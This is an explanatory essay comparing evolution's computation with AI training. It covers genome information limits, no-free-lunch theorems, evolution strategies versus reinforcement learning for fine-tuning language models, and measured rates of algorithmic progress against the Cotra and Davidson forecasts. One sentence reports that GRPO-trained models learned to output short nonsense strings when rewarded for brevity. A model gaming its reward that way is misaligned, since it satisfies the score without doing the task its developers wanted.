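The choice of limit matters a great deal for recent evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps seven million years ago, or about 280,000 human generations. At 600 bits per generation, selection could have added at most 170 million bits since then, or about 21 megabytes, roughly the text of twenty long novels. With the same cost, the older limit allows about 8,400 bits, or one kilobyte. The claim that selection had time to produce only a very short program for human intelligence therefore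 depends heavily on which calculation one accepts.

Selection also has to preserve the information it has accumulated, because mutations keep damaging it. Older estimates put the number of sites that selection can maintain at about one divided by the mutation rate. For humans, whose mutation rate is roughly one in a hundred million per letter per generation, that would be about a hundred million sites, or 3% of the genome. Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection spread over many sites can maintain much more. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 sites each, and selection was so weak that the better variant was present at any given site only about two-thirds of the time. Together the sites still held 88 bits. Fewer than one random genome in 10^26 would have had so many of the better variants, although hardly any single site showed clear signs of selection.

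### A compact disc and 10^41 FLOP

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each can take four values, so the genome can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Evolution's optimisation power, measured against random DNA of the same length, can't exceed that, however long evolution ran and however many animals took part.

The true figure is probably much lower. Hledík and colleagues estimate that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection, and that portion could hold at most 900 million bits. Many alternative sequences there would work equally well, so each letter carries less than the maximum of two bits. However, their simulation suggests that the rest of the genome could hold a lot of information that would go unnoticed at any single site.

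The evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, which is more than 10^31 operations for each bit the genome can hold. The anchor and the genome's capacity can both be correct despite this gap, because the anchor is an amount of computation and the capacity is an amount of stored information.

Most of the computation in the anchor left no trace in any genome. A worm does about 6 billion FLOP in a week, but the number of offspring it leaves might convey a few bits at most. Other worms of its species go through nearly the same test at the same time. Doubling the number of worms doubles the FLOP, but it doesn't increase the amount of information the genome can hold, and the added worms may provide little new information.

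Much of the effort also went into maintaining existing adaptations. Once a species has adapted to its surroundings, selection may for a million generations only remove harmful mutations. The animals' brains keep running, so the FLOP total keeps rising while the information in the genome stays the same.

The remaining difference comes from the logarithm. The code of the ten-dial bicycle lock holds 33 bits whether the thief needs ten billion tries or, by listening for clicks, only 100. A forecaster therefore has no fixed rate for converting between bits and FLOP.

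This limits what either figure can support on its own. The small size of the genome is a reason to think that a design for a learning brain has a fairly short description, as Byrnes believes, though the description also relies on a cell that can read it and a world for the brain to learn from. It isn't a reason to think the design is easy to find. Similarly, the enormous FLOP total may show that evolution was an expensive search, but it doesn't show that what evolution found is complicated. (How many bits a network gains from each training example is a separate question, and the answer affects how wasteful evolution looks beside gradient descent.)

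### Every possible scoring rule

Even a perfect unit wouldn't allow a forecaster to carry results from one search over to another. David Wolpert and William Macready showed why in "No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" (1997). They considered all the ways of assigning scores to a finite set of designs, and all the searches that never test the same design twice. For any two such searches, A and B, and any number of trials:

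sum over all scoring rules of P(results seen by A) = sum over all scoring rules of P(results seen by B)

All search methods do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible scoring rule. A method that beats random guessing under some scoring rules must therefore do worse than random guessing under others.

For example, if each of three planes either flies or doesn't, there are eight possible combinations of results. If the first plane tested flies, four combinations remain, and each untested plane flies in two of them. The first result therefore gives no information about which plane to test next, so no strategy can do better than another.

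Swapping parts one at a time works well for the hobbyist only because each part has a version that is better regardless of the other parts. For every scoring rule like this, there are others under which each improvement takes her further from the best plane. If each of her 1,024 planes either flies or doesn't, there are 2^1024 possible scoring rules, around 10^308, and almost all of them have no pattern.

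The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't prove that general-purpose intelligence is impossible, as people sometimes claim, because real problems aren't drawn at random from all possible ones. They obey physical laws, and similar designs usually perform similarly. The theorem also counts only trials of different designs, so it leaves out the computation needed to choose each trial and the waste when evolution repeatedly tests almost identical animals. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a simplified form of Legg and Hutter's measure and took it as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

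The theorem means that one search's performance on a problem can predict another's only if both can exploit some of the same structure in the problem. Evolution produced eyes, which it could hardly have done unless small changes could improve an eye step by step. Gradient-based training also proceeds by small steps, so it has some chance of succeeding on the same kind of problem. An engineer who designs a lens from the laws of optics exploits a different regularity, so the number of generations evolution needed is a very poor guide to how long she will take.

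The ceiling argument assumes less than this, because it involves repeating the same search on the same problem. But a simplified world may be a different problem, and the theorem gives no reason to expect evolution to work there at all.

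## How much more a gradient learns from each trial than selection does

Evolution and gradient-based training both proceed by small steps, but selection uses only one overall result, such as how many offspring an animal left, while a gradient gives a separate slope for every weight. If this made training more efficient than evolution by a constant factor, a forecaster could divide evolution's computation by that factor to get the computation needed for training.

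### Seven billion slopes at once

The obvious way to find a slope is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see how the error changes. Finding the slopes for all *n* weights this way takes *n* + 1 runs. *Backpropagation*, the method training programs use, finds them all with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

A simple network might have two weights in a row. If the input is 2 and the first weight is 3, a signal of 6 reaches the second weight. If that weight is 0.5, the output is 3. The right answer is 5, and the error is the square of the difference, which is 4. Working backwards, the program calculates that the slope of the error with respect to the output is −4. The second weight multiplies a signal of 6, so the error's slope with respect to that weight is −4 × 6 = −24. The slope with respect to the signal between the weights is −4 × 0.5 = −2. The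 first weight multiplies an input of 2, so the slope with respect to that weight is −2 × 2 = −4. The program calculated the slope at the output once and used it for both weights. In a large network, enormous numbers of weights share intermediate results like this, so the backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

A language model's forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. With 7 billion weights, that is 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP, or 4.2 × 10^10 including the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Finding the same gradient by changing the weights one at a time would take about 10^20 FLOP, or 2.3 billion times as much. At that rate, all the computation used to train GPT-4 would process about 210,000 tokens, the length of one long novel.

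The saving is about a factor of *n*/3, so for a model with 30 billion weights it would be ten orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives the same figure for gradient-based training, but the match is a coincidence, because his figure doesn't come from counting weights. Evolution also varied genomes, not the connections in brains, and for the human genome's three billion letters the same calculation would give about nine orders of magnitude.

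Evolution doesn't test letters one at a time, though. A newborn animal carries many mutations at once, and selection acts on their combined effect.

### Mutations that average out to a gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple kind of artificial evolution. It starts with a single network and adds a small random number to every weight. If the error has not risen, the changed network replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays, and the process repeats. They proved that, as the mutations get smaller, the weights move on average by:

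average change per step = −(σ ÷ √(2π)) × (gradient ÷ length of the gradient)

Here σ is the typical size of the mutation to each weight. The formula describes gradient descent with steps of a fixed length. About half of all small random changes increase the error, and rejecting them leaves a slight downhill bias. The sideways movements cancel out when averaged over many runs. If the rule sometimes accepts a worse network, with a probability that falls as the error rises, the average movement becomes ordinary gradient descent.

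They checked this by training a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. So did the average of 100 runs with a deeper network of 7,489 weights.

A single run wanders much more. The formulas of Whitelam and colleagues imply that, for a network with *n* weights, the sideways movement in each step is about √(π*n*) times as long as the average downhill movement. That is 150 times for their deeper network, and would be 150,000 times for one with 7 billion weights. Sideways movements partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while total downhill movement grows in proportion to the number of steps if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Downhill movement would then overtake the wandering after about π*n* steps, or 22 billion steps for the larger network. Mutation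 and selection go in the same direction as a gradient on average, but that doesn't reduce the number of trials they need.

It also covers only independent networks with small mutations. Larger mutations can still produce learning, but of a different kind. Methods in which members of a population exchange information, as in sexual reproduction, don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

### Thirty copies of a language model

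*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary method with a population of 30 to *fine-tune* language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning means giving an already trained model further training for a particular task. Researchers had previously used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with a few million weights at most, and wandering had seemed to rule out evolutionary methods for large models.

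Their method is an *evolution strategy*. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores every copy on the same questions. It then changes the original by:

change = (step size ÷ 30) × sum over copies of (standardised score × noise)

A standardised score is positive if the copy did better than the population's average and negative if it did worse. The original therefore moves towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. The program runs no backward pass and measures only each copy's score.

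The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions and gradients make its more successful answers likelier. Every method got the same number of evaluations. These are four of the seven models they tested:

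| Model | Accuracy before | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models, and in most cases it needed less than a fifth of the evaluations to match it. When the reward favoured brief answers, models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense unless the training included a penalty for straying from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy didn't do this, even without the penalty.

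A later comparison found a much smaller lead for the evolution strategy. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer Qwen model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks. After 300 rounds, the evolution strategy reached 78.6% on Countdown and GRPO reached 74.5%. On chemistry questions, the evolution strategy scored 76.5% and GRPO 74.9%, though after 100 rounds the evolution strategy was behind, at 68.1%. The choice of models or the reinforcement learning setup may explain some of the earlier lead.

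Hoy and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved. After 100 rounds on Countdown, the evolution strategy had moved them 87 times as far as GRPO had. Nearly all of this was a random walk, whose expected length is:

distance = step size × √(number of weights × rounds ÷ population)

With their step size of 0.00075 and 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87, and they measured 87.28. After four tasks and 400 rounds it gives 173, and they measured 173.00. The wandering did some harm. Over the four tasks, the evolution strategy's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose slightly to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy improved and GRPO got worse.

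### The directions that matter

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain how a model can improve while moving almost entirely in useless directions. For a 7-billion-weight model and a population of 30, they calculate about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each useful one. Irrelevant movement does little harm if the score hardly changes in that direction, just as a walker can stray a long way along the floor of a valley without climbing. In their analysis, the expected gain from one round is roughly:

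gain = α × *s* − α² × *K* ÷ (2*N*)

Here α is the step size, *s* is the steepness of the slope (less a discount for unreliable scores), *K* is the total curvature over all directions, and *N* is the number of copies in the population. Curvature measures how quickly the score falls as the weights move to either side. A larger population reduces only the second term, so extra copies add almost nothing once that term is small. Dailey and colleagues found that the gain levelled off at around 30 copies on small Sudoku puzzles.

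Suppose the scores are exact, and the score curves equally in *r* directions and is flat in all the others. With the best step size, about *r* evaluations of noisy copies then gain as much as one gradient step. Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations, so the noisy copies need about *r*/3 times as much computation for the same gain, however many weights the model has. For a model with 7 billion weights, that ratio is about 2.3 billion if the score curves in every direction, and about 100 if it curves in only 300.

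There is good evidence that *r* is small in fine-tuning. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that trained language models have a low *intrinsic dimension*, meaning that researchers can restrict all the weights to moving together along a small number of directions and still fine-tune the model about as well. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 adjustable numbers. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small set of strongly curved directions accounts for most of the improvement. According to Cognizant's summary of that paper, larger models have fewer such directions. Cognizant's laboratory also produced the original fine-tuning results and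 the analysis of the irrelevant movement, so much of the case for small populations comes from one group.

*Hyper-ES* (2026), by contrast, argues that searching all the weights at once can let the model drift a long way with little progress, which makes training unstable. It proposes searching a much smaller space, built from directions already known to reduce the error.

None of this gives *r* for the evolution of a brain. Fine-tuning starts with a model that gradients have trained on an enormous amount of text, so a few directions may be enough to bring out an ability the model mostly has. Training from random weights may involve far more directions. Dailey and colleagues trained one network from random weights with a population of 16, but the network had only 60,000 weights and its task was to recognise handwritten digits.

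Evolution strategies can also improve a model using changes that are all harmful at full size. Natural selection can't do this, because an animal can't inherit a small fraction of its parent's mutation. In much of the training that Dailey and colleagues observed, all 30 copies scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. The noise was large enough to damage every copy, but the differences between their scores still showed which directions were better, and the program then took a much smaller step. Keeping the best copy would have made the model worse. When the researchers shrank that copy's noise to the size of a normal step, the model did improve, though less than with the weighted average.

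### Learning from scores alone

Selection may be unable to produce some designs, however long it runs. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which mechanisms could evolve in realistic populations and periods of time, since a purely random search would take exponentially long. In his model, every combination of conditions has an ideal response, and an organism's performance is how closely its responses match the ideal on average. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants and favours those that perform better. A type of mechanism is *evolvable* if this process reliably gets close to the ideal and the numbers of generations and mutants it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

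Selection in this model depends only on total performance, not on which responses were wrong. Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, proved in 2008 that this makes the model equivalent to a restricted form of learning, in which the learner can only propose rules and be told approximately how well each agrees with the right answers on average. The learner never sees individual examples.

Suppose 30 signs of the season can each be present or absent, and a plant should flower only when an odd number of the signs in some hidden group are present. There are about a billion possible groups. If all combinations of signs are equally common, a plant that responds to the wrong group flowers correctly exactly half the time, even if its group differs from the right one by a single sign. Selection therefore can't favour groups that are closer to the right one. But a person who saw the signs and the right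 response on about 40 days could almost certainly find the group with simple algebra, because each day rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

Gradient descent usually fails on this problem too. Each slope is an average over many examples, and the averages are almost the same whichever group is correct. Gradient descent therefore has little advantage over selection here, although a method that examines individual cases has an enormous advantage.

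The theory also suggests why gradients have only a limited advantage over selection on problems that gradients can solve. If a slope is an average, selection can estimate it by comparing the average performance of slightly different variants, though this takes perhaps *n* times as many trials. In Valiant's framework, a mechanism can still be evolvable despite that slowdown, even when *n* is in the billions. The framework can therefore help to show whether selection could find a design, but not whether finding it would take 10^31 or 10^41 FLOP.

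### One bit for a whole answer

A gradient for 7 billion weights doesn't contain 7 billion facts about the world. When a model trains on text, the only news in each trial is which token came next:

bits from one token = −log2(probability the model gave to that token)

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the model considers them all equally likely, learning which one is right provides about 17 bits of information. If the model already gave the right token a one in eight chance, it provides 3 bits. Backpropagation can use those few bits to work out how each weight should change because the program has a complete description of the network. This computation gives a gradient an advantage over selection even when both receive the same information.

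Reinforcement learning often gets much less news. If a model writes a whole answer and learns only whether it passed, and its chance of passing is *p*, the result provides on average:

bits from one answer = −*p* × log2 *p* − (1 − *p*) × log2(1 − *p*)

| Chance of passing | Bits per answer | Answers needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

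Suppose a worked solution is 1,000 tokens long and provides an average of one bit per token. A model that learns to predict it receives 1,000 bits. A model that writes its own solution of the same length and gets a pass-or-fail grade receives at most one bit, and an average of about a hundredth of a bit per attempt if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The difference in useful information is smaller, because many of the 1,000 bits concern wording, while the grade concerns exactly what the developer wants. Nobody has a general way to separate the useful bits from those about wording.

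A pass-or-fail result contains little information, which helps to explain how an evolution strategy can compete with reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO use gradients, but they can't extract more information than the result contains. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, so it learns nothing if they all fail. The smallest Qwen model solved 0.1% of Countdown problems before training. If its chance of success was the same on every problem and only correct answers earned a reward, 97% of its groups of 30 attempts would have contained no successes.

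Richer scores help evolution strategies too. Cho and Han report in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that a population of 1 can be enough when the score is based on the probability the model gives to the right text, whereas pass-or-fail scoring often needs about 30. They attribute the gap mainly to the design of the reward. Two slightly different models may get the same number of answers right, which makes their pass-or-fail scores identical, but the probabilities they give to the right answers will almost always differ.

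The information an evolution strategy gets from its trials takes up very little space. The Sudoku training had 500 rounds with 30 copies each, which makes 15,000 scores. At 16 bits per score, they fill 30 kilobytes. The computer generates the noise from short starting numbers called seeds, so anyone with the original model, the seeds and the scores could reconstruct the final model exactly, even though all 7 billion weights changed.

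### Ten times or ten billion times

There is no fixed exchange rate between selection and gradient-based training. Even in the simple case with *r* curved directions, the rate depends on the problem and on where the search starts. It also depends on the kind of feedback. With pass-or-fail rewards on Countdown, the evolution strategy needed fewer evaluations than the gradient-based methods, so the rate was below one. If a designer can score the whole result but can't calculate slopes, as when comparing two different learning algorithms, there is no gradient to compare with selection.

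The two methods may have slightly different objectives. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolution strategy as maximising the average score of the noisy copies, whereas reinforcement learning improves a single model. A model that scores well only with its exact weights may therefore meet reinforcement learning's objective but not the evolution strategy's.

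A forecaster who thinks gradient descent needs ten orders of magnitude less compute than selection would reduce the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^31 FLOP, while one who thinks it needs a tenth as much would reduce it to 10^40. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how many directions mattered in the evolution of the brain, which nobody has measured.

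## What human research adds, and whether it can be forecast

People invented backpropagation, so a forecaster who adjusts for its advantage over natural selection is adjusting for one product of human research. Researchers have kept making other discoveries, and anyone forecasting when human-level AI will arrive has to estimate how much future ones will contribute. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can do this. Several forecasters have tried, and some of their estimates are now old enough to check.

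### Designs nobody has to build

Suppose a company has 6 × 10^23 FLOP for one training run. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token, so the company could train a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text, or one with 100 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. Trying ten sizes would take ten times as much compute. Researchers instead train many small models, fit a formula that relates size, data and error, and use it to choose the size of the large model. This lets them reject the other sizes without training them at full scale. Natural selection can reject a bad genome only after it has started to build an animal.

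But the formula may be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of the increase to add weights. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced the error to Kaplan's team using small test models, leaving some weights out of the count, and keeping the warm-up period the same length in every run.

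Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculated in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* how much computation the mistake would waste. The two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, but Kaplan's is less efficient at larger sizes. At 2023 budgets, a developer who followed it would need 3.7 times as much computation for the same result. It isn't clear how many developers followed it. A theory of the problem lets researchers rule out nearly every candidate without testing it, but if the theory is wrong, they also rule out good candidates.

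Researchers also start from what earlier searches found. They took the idea of a neural network from the brain, and each year's published training methods build on the previous year's. They can also pass on what a trained model has learned through *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% of the computation to train. The 3% leaves out the computation already used to train the larger model. Whether distillation reduces the computation needed for AI therefore depends on whether a forecaster counts one training run or everything that led up to it. The total for evolution is ambiguous in the same way.

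### An input worked out from its output

Some of what goes into research is easy to count, such as people, years of work, experiments and the computation those experiments use. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress, which extends Cotra's, links the inputs to the results through a single number, *r*, called the returns to research:

yearly gain in efficiency = (yearly growth in research inputs)^*r*

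If *r* is 1, doubling the inputs doubles the efficiency of training. If *r* is 2, doubling the inputs quadruples it.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, shows how little of this anyone has measured. It keeps *r* at 1.25 and assumes that research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3, which matches Epoch's estimate that training becomes three times as efficient every year. Davidson had set input growth at about 18% a year. The higher figure came from fitting the model to Epoch's estimate, not from evidence that AI companies were more than doubling their research effort annually. At that rate, inputs would grow more than 6,000-fold in a decade, and most of the increase would have to be computation for experiments, because there aren't enough people.

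If efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is the guess in the Epoch AI piece, the same inputs imply an *r* of about 2.6. The number of researchers doesn't show which value is right, how good their ideas are, or how close they are to the next important one.

### What a fixed result costs

Forecasters therefore usually ignore the inputs and measure *algorithmic progress*, which is how much better methods reduce the computation needed for a fixed result over time. The most direct way is to repeat an old task with newer methods. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019, and trained each until it did as well as AlexNet, the 2012 network. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had improved 1.7-fold each year.

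Nobody can repeat the latest language models this way, because their developers don't publish their training methods. One alternative is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it, and see how quickly their training computation fell. With so few models, the estimates can be ridiculous. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. If that happened every month, the computation required would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

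Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model, mostly built at Epoch and published in December 2025. They began with 1,324 scores, which 179 AI models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Their method gives every model a number for its ability and every benchmark a number for its difficulty, and chooses the numbers so that a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. They then assumed that:

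ability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating *k* required models that differed in size but shared the same methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

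Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 around the estimate of six, mainly because *k* is so uncertain. Using Llama 2 alone, *k* is 0.20 and the yearly gain is fourfold. Using Llama 3.1 alone, *k* is 0.12 and the gain is twentyfold. So the estimate for the whole industry depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

The table compares this estimate with Cotra's assumption and with other estimates that Epoch AI collected, including those of Aaron Scher and of Parker Whitfill and colleagues. Some of the ranges are 95% intervals, while Scher's and the Epoch AI author's are 80% intervals around a personal guess.

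| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | 1.3 times | – |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
| Epoch's estimate of 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI author's guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's guess, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

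*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a still higher estimate, but leaving out two models noticeably lowered the average slope. All these estimates mostly miss progress in the training after pretraining, because companies publish little about how much computation it takes. The benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if developers train for the tests.

The requirement likely falls several-fold a year, but the exact rate matters a great deal. Over five years, a threefold annual fall compounds to a factor of 243, and a tenfold fall to a factor of 100,000.

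### Better lessons or better learners

All of these methods measure what is left over after accounting for computation. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling this remainder "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because much of it comes from better training data.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each period between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The text ranged from pages that Reddit users had recommended to a far larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help. The newest text reduced the computation needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of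 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

If those gains multiplied, the newest text and recipe together would be 44 times as efficient. Patel and Han estimate that the two together improved efficiency 1.57-fold per year, or about 15 times over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap when they removed improvements one at a time from a small model. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but all the improvements together gave 7.9. In both cases the real total was about a third of the product, so combining the gains reported in separate papers would overestimate progress considerably.

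Patel and Han argue that work on the models themselves did matter, mainly because it made large training runs possible by preventing gradients from exploding and computers from running out of memory. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives another reason to doubt that these gains form a steady trend. Developers constantly tune their training for new chips and larger models, but each round of tuning can yield only a limited gain, so many rounds won't necessarily add up to exponential growth. Other advances, such as training a model on people's preferences, let it do different things and are hard to express as reductions in compute.

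### A gap that widens with scale

Epoch's 2024 estimate implied that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements to find where that gain came from. Most saved less than half the computation, and all of them together raised efficiency less than tenfold on a small model. Allowing for advances they hadn't tested, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

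Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by changing the size of the models. Before 2017 the leading language networks were LSTMs, which read a text one token after another. The *Transformer*, introduced that year, can compare all the tokens in a passage directly, and nearly all current language models use it. The team trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

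When they extended the two lines to the budgets of 2023, the total gain was a factor of 3,360. Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and correcting Kaplan's rule contributed a factor of 3.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes make up 88% of the total. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 might come from data, from advances they didn't test, or from errors in the lines.

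Those errors could be large. The LSTMs used less than about 10^17 FLOP each, and the extrapolation extends to 1.3 × 10^22, five orders of magnitude more. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, which might do better with the same effort. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the factor of 352.

If the result holds, a statement about the speed of algorithmic progress has to specify a scale and a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger Transformers of one fixed design, using about four times as much computation each year. These models become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs of equal ability, but no more efficient relative to other Transformers. The gain requires no new invention, because it comes from using a 2017 invention at larger scale. A forecaster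 might mistakenly credit the 63% to this year's researchers and expect it to continue even if computation stopped growing.

### GPT-2 without the Transformer

These results can also be used to test Yudkowsky's objection, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, to Cotra's assumption that the computation required halves every two or three years. He argued that, if this were true, researchers in 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, which was released in 2019, without the Transformer by using about twice as much computation. Similarly, programmers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to write a program that played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. He thought both conclusions were plainly false.

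Published estimates support the GPT-2 example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern Transformer is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 budgets. GPT-2 lacked some later refinements, but by their count the improvements that don't depend on size contribute a factor of only 2.6, and dividing that out still leaves a factor of about 30. Other researchers they cite estimate the gain from the Transformer at 20 to 60 times. Even a gain of 20 times is ten times what Cotra's rate allows.

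Her rate was too smooth, and it was also too low, even if she meant it as a long-run average of uneven progress. From 2012 to 2023 it gives a total of roughly 20, while Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives 3,360.

Nobody has run the Go experiment, and there may be no factor to find. Yudkowsky recalls that in 2006 networks more than a few layers deep didn't train. In 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 models because nobody knew how to use the extra computation to make one better model. A discount rate can describe an improvement only if the old method would eventually match the new one with more computation. When extra computation makes no difference to the old method, no finite discount applies. This agrees with Patel and Han's view that the most valuable research made large amounts of computation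 usable.

### How the forecasts fared

Moravec's forecast of computing power came true almost on schedule, but it didn't account for research. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Moravec defends 2010 as a date for AI by arguing that computers improve so fast that an error of three orders of magnitude would delay AI by only ten years. This is true if the error is in the estimate of the brain's computing power, but it doesn't help if nobody knows what program to run.

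Cotra did include such a term, but she said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. She started from the image-recognition result, a halving every 16 months, and assumed a slower rate for sensible reasons. Researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that didn't exist, and such a model might require progress on several problems at once. Yudkowsky suspected that the report had used an adjustable number of this sort to arrive at a date 30 years away. He cited the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put AI 30 years ahead.

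Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, checked the numbers in 2026 with figures that John Crox had compiled from Epoch's data. The figures are for *effective compute*, which is the computation available multiplied by the efficiency of the methods:

| | Forecast growth per year | Observed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
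| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The forecast for computation is the forecast total divided by 1.3. That 3.6 appears twice is a coincidence.)

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, which is impressive because they were predicting an enormous construction programme that had barely started. They left out the growing length of training runs. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the total error comes from the efficiency of methods, the term that represented human research.

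The effect on dates is large. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives Cotra's median requirement as 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 22 years, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 12. Cotra's own median date was later than the 22-year figure suggests, partly because her model assumes that spending growth will slow.

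Alexander attributes the error to the choice of benchmark. Later work found that measured progress can vary by an order of magnitude between tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. If much of the gain comes from using a few inventions at increasingly large scales, the threefold growth in efficiency depends partly on the growth in computation, and the term for research, which was the least accurate, may have measured something besides research. The two rows of the table would then not be independent, and a shortage of chips or money would slow both.

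Alexander also reports that Davidson's model, corrected with Epoch's numbers, predicts human-level AI in 2030, and he takes this as a success for the method. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, apparently the recalculation he had in mind, attributes only part of the change to faster growth in computation and efficiency, which moves the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest comes from a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the computation required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The author admits that this judgement is hard to base on evidence.

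Because 2030 hasn't arrived, Alexander can only compare the corrected date with what most forecasters now expect. The record so far supports Cotra's assumptions about computation and counts against her assumption about methods. We can't yet tell whether 10^35 FLOP, or any other figure derived from biology, was a good estimate of what human-level AI requires.

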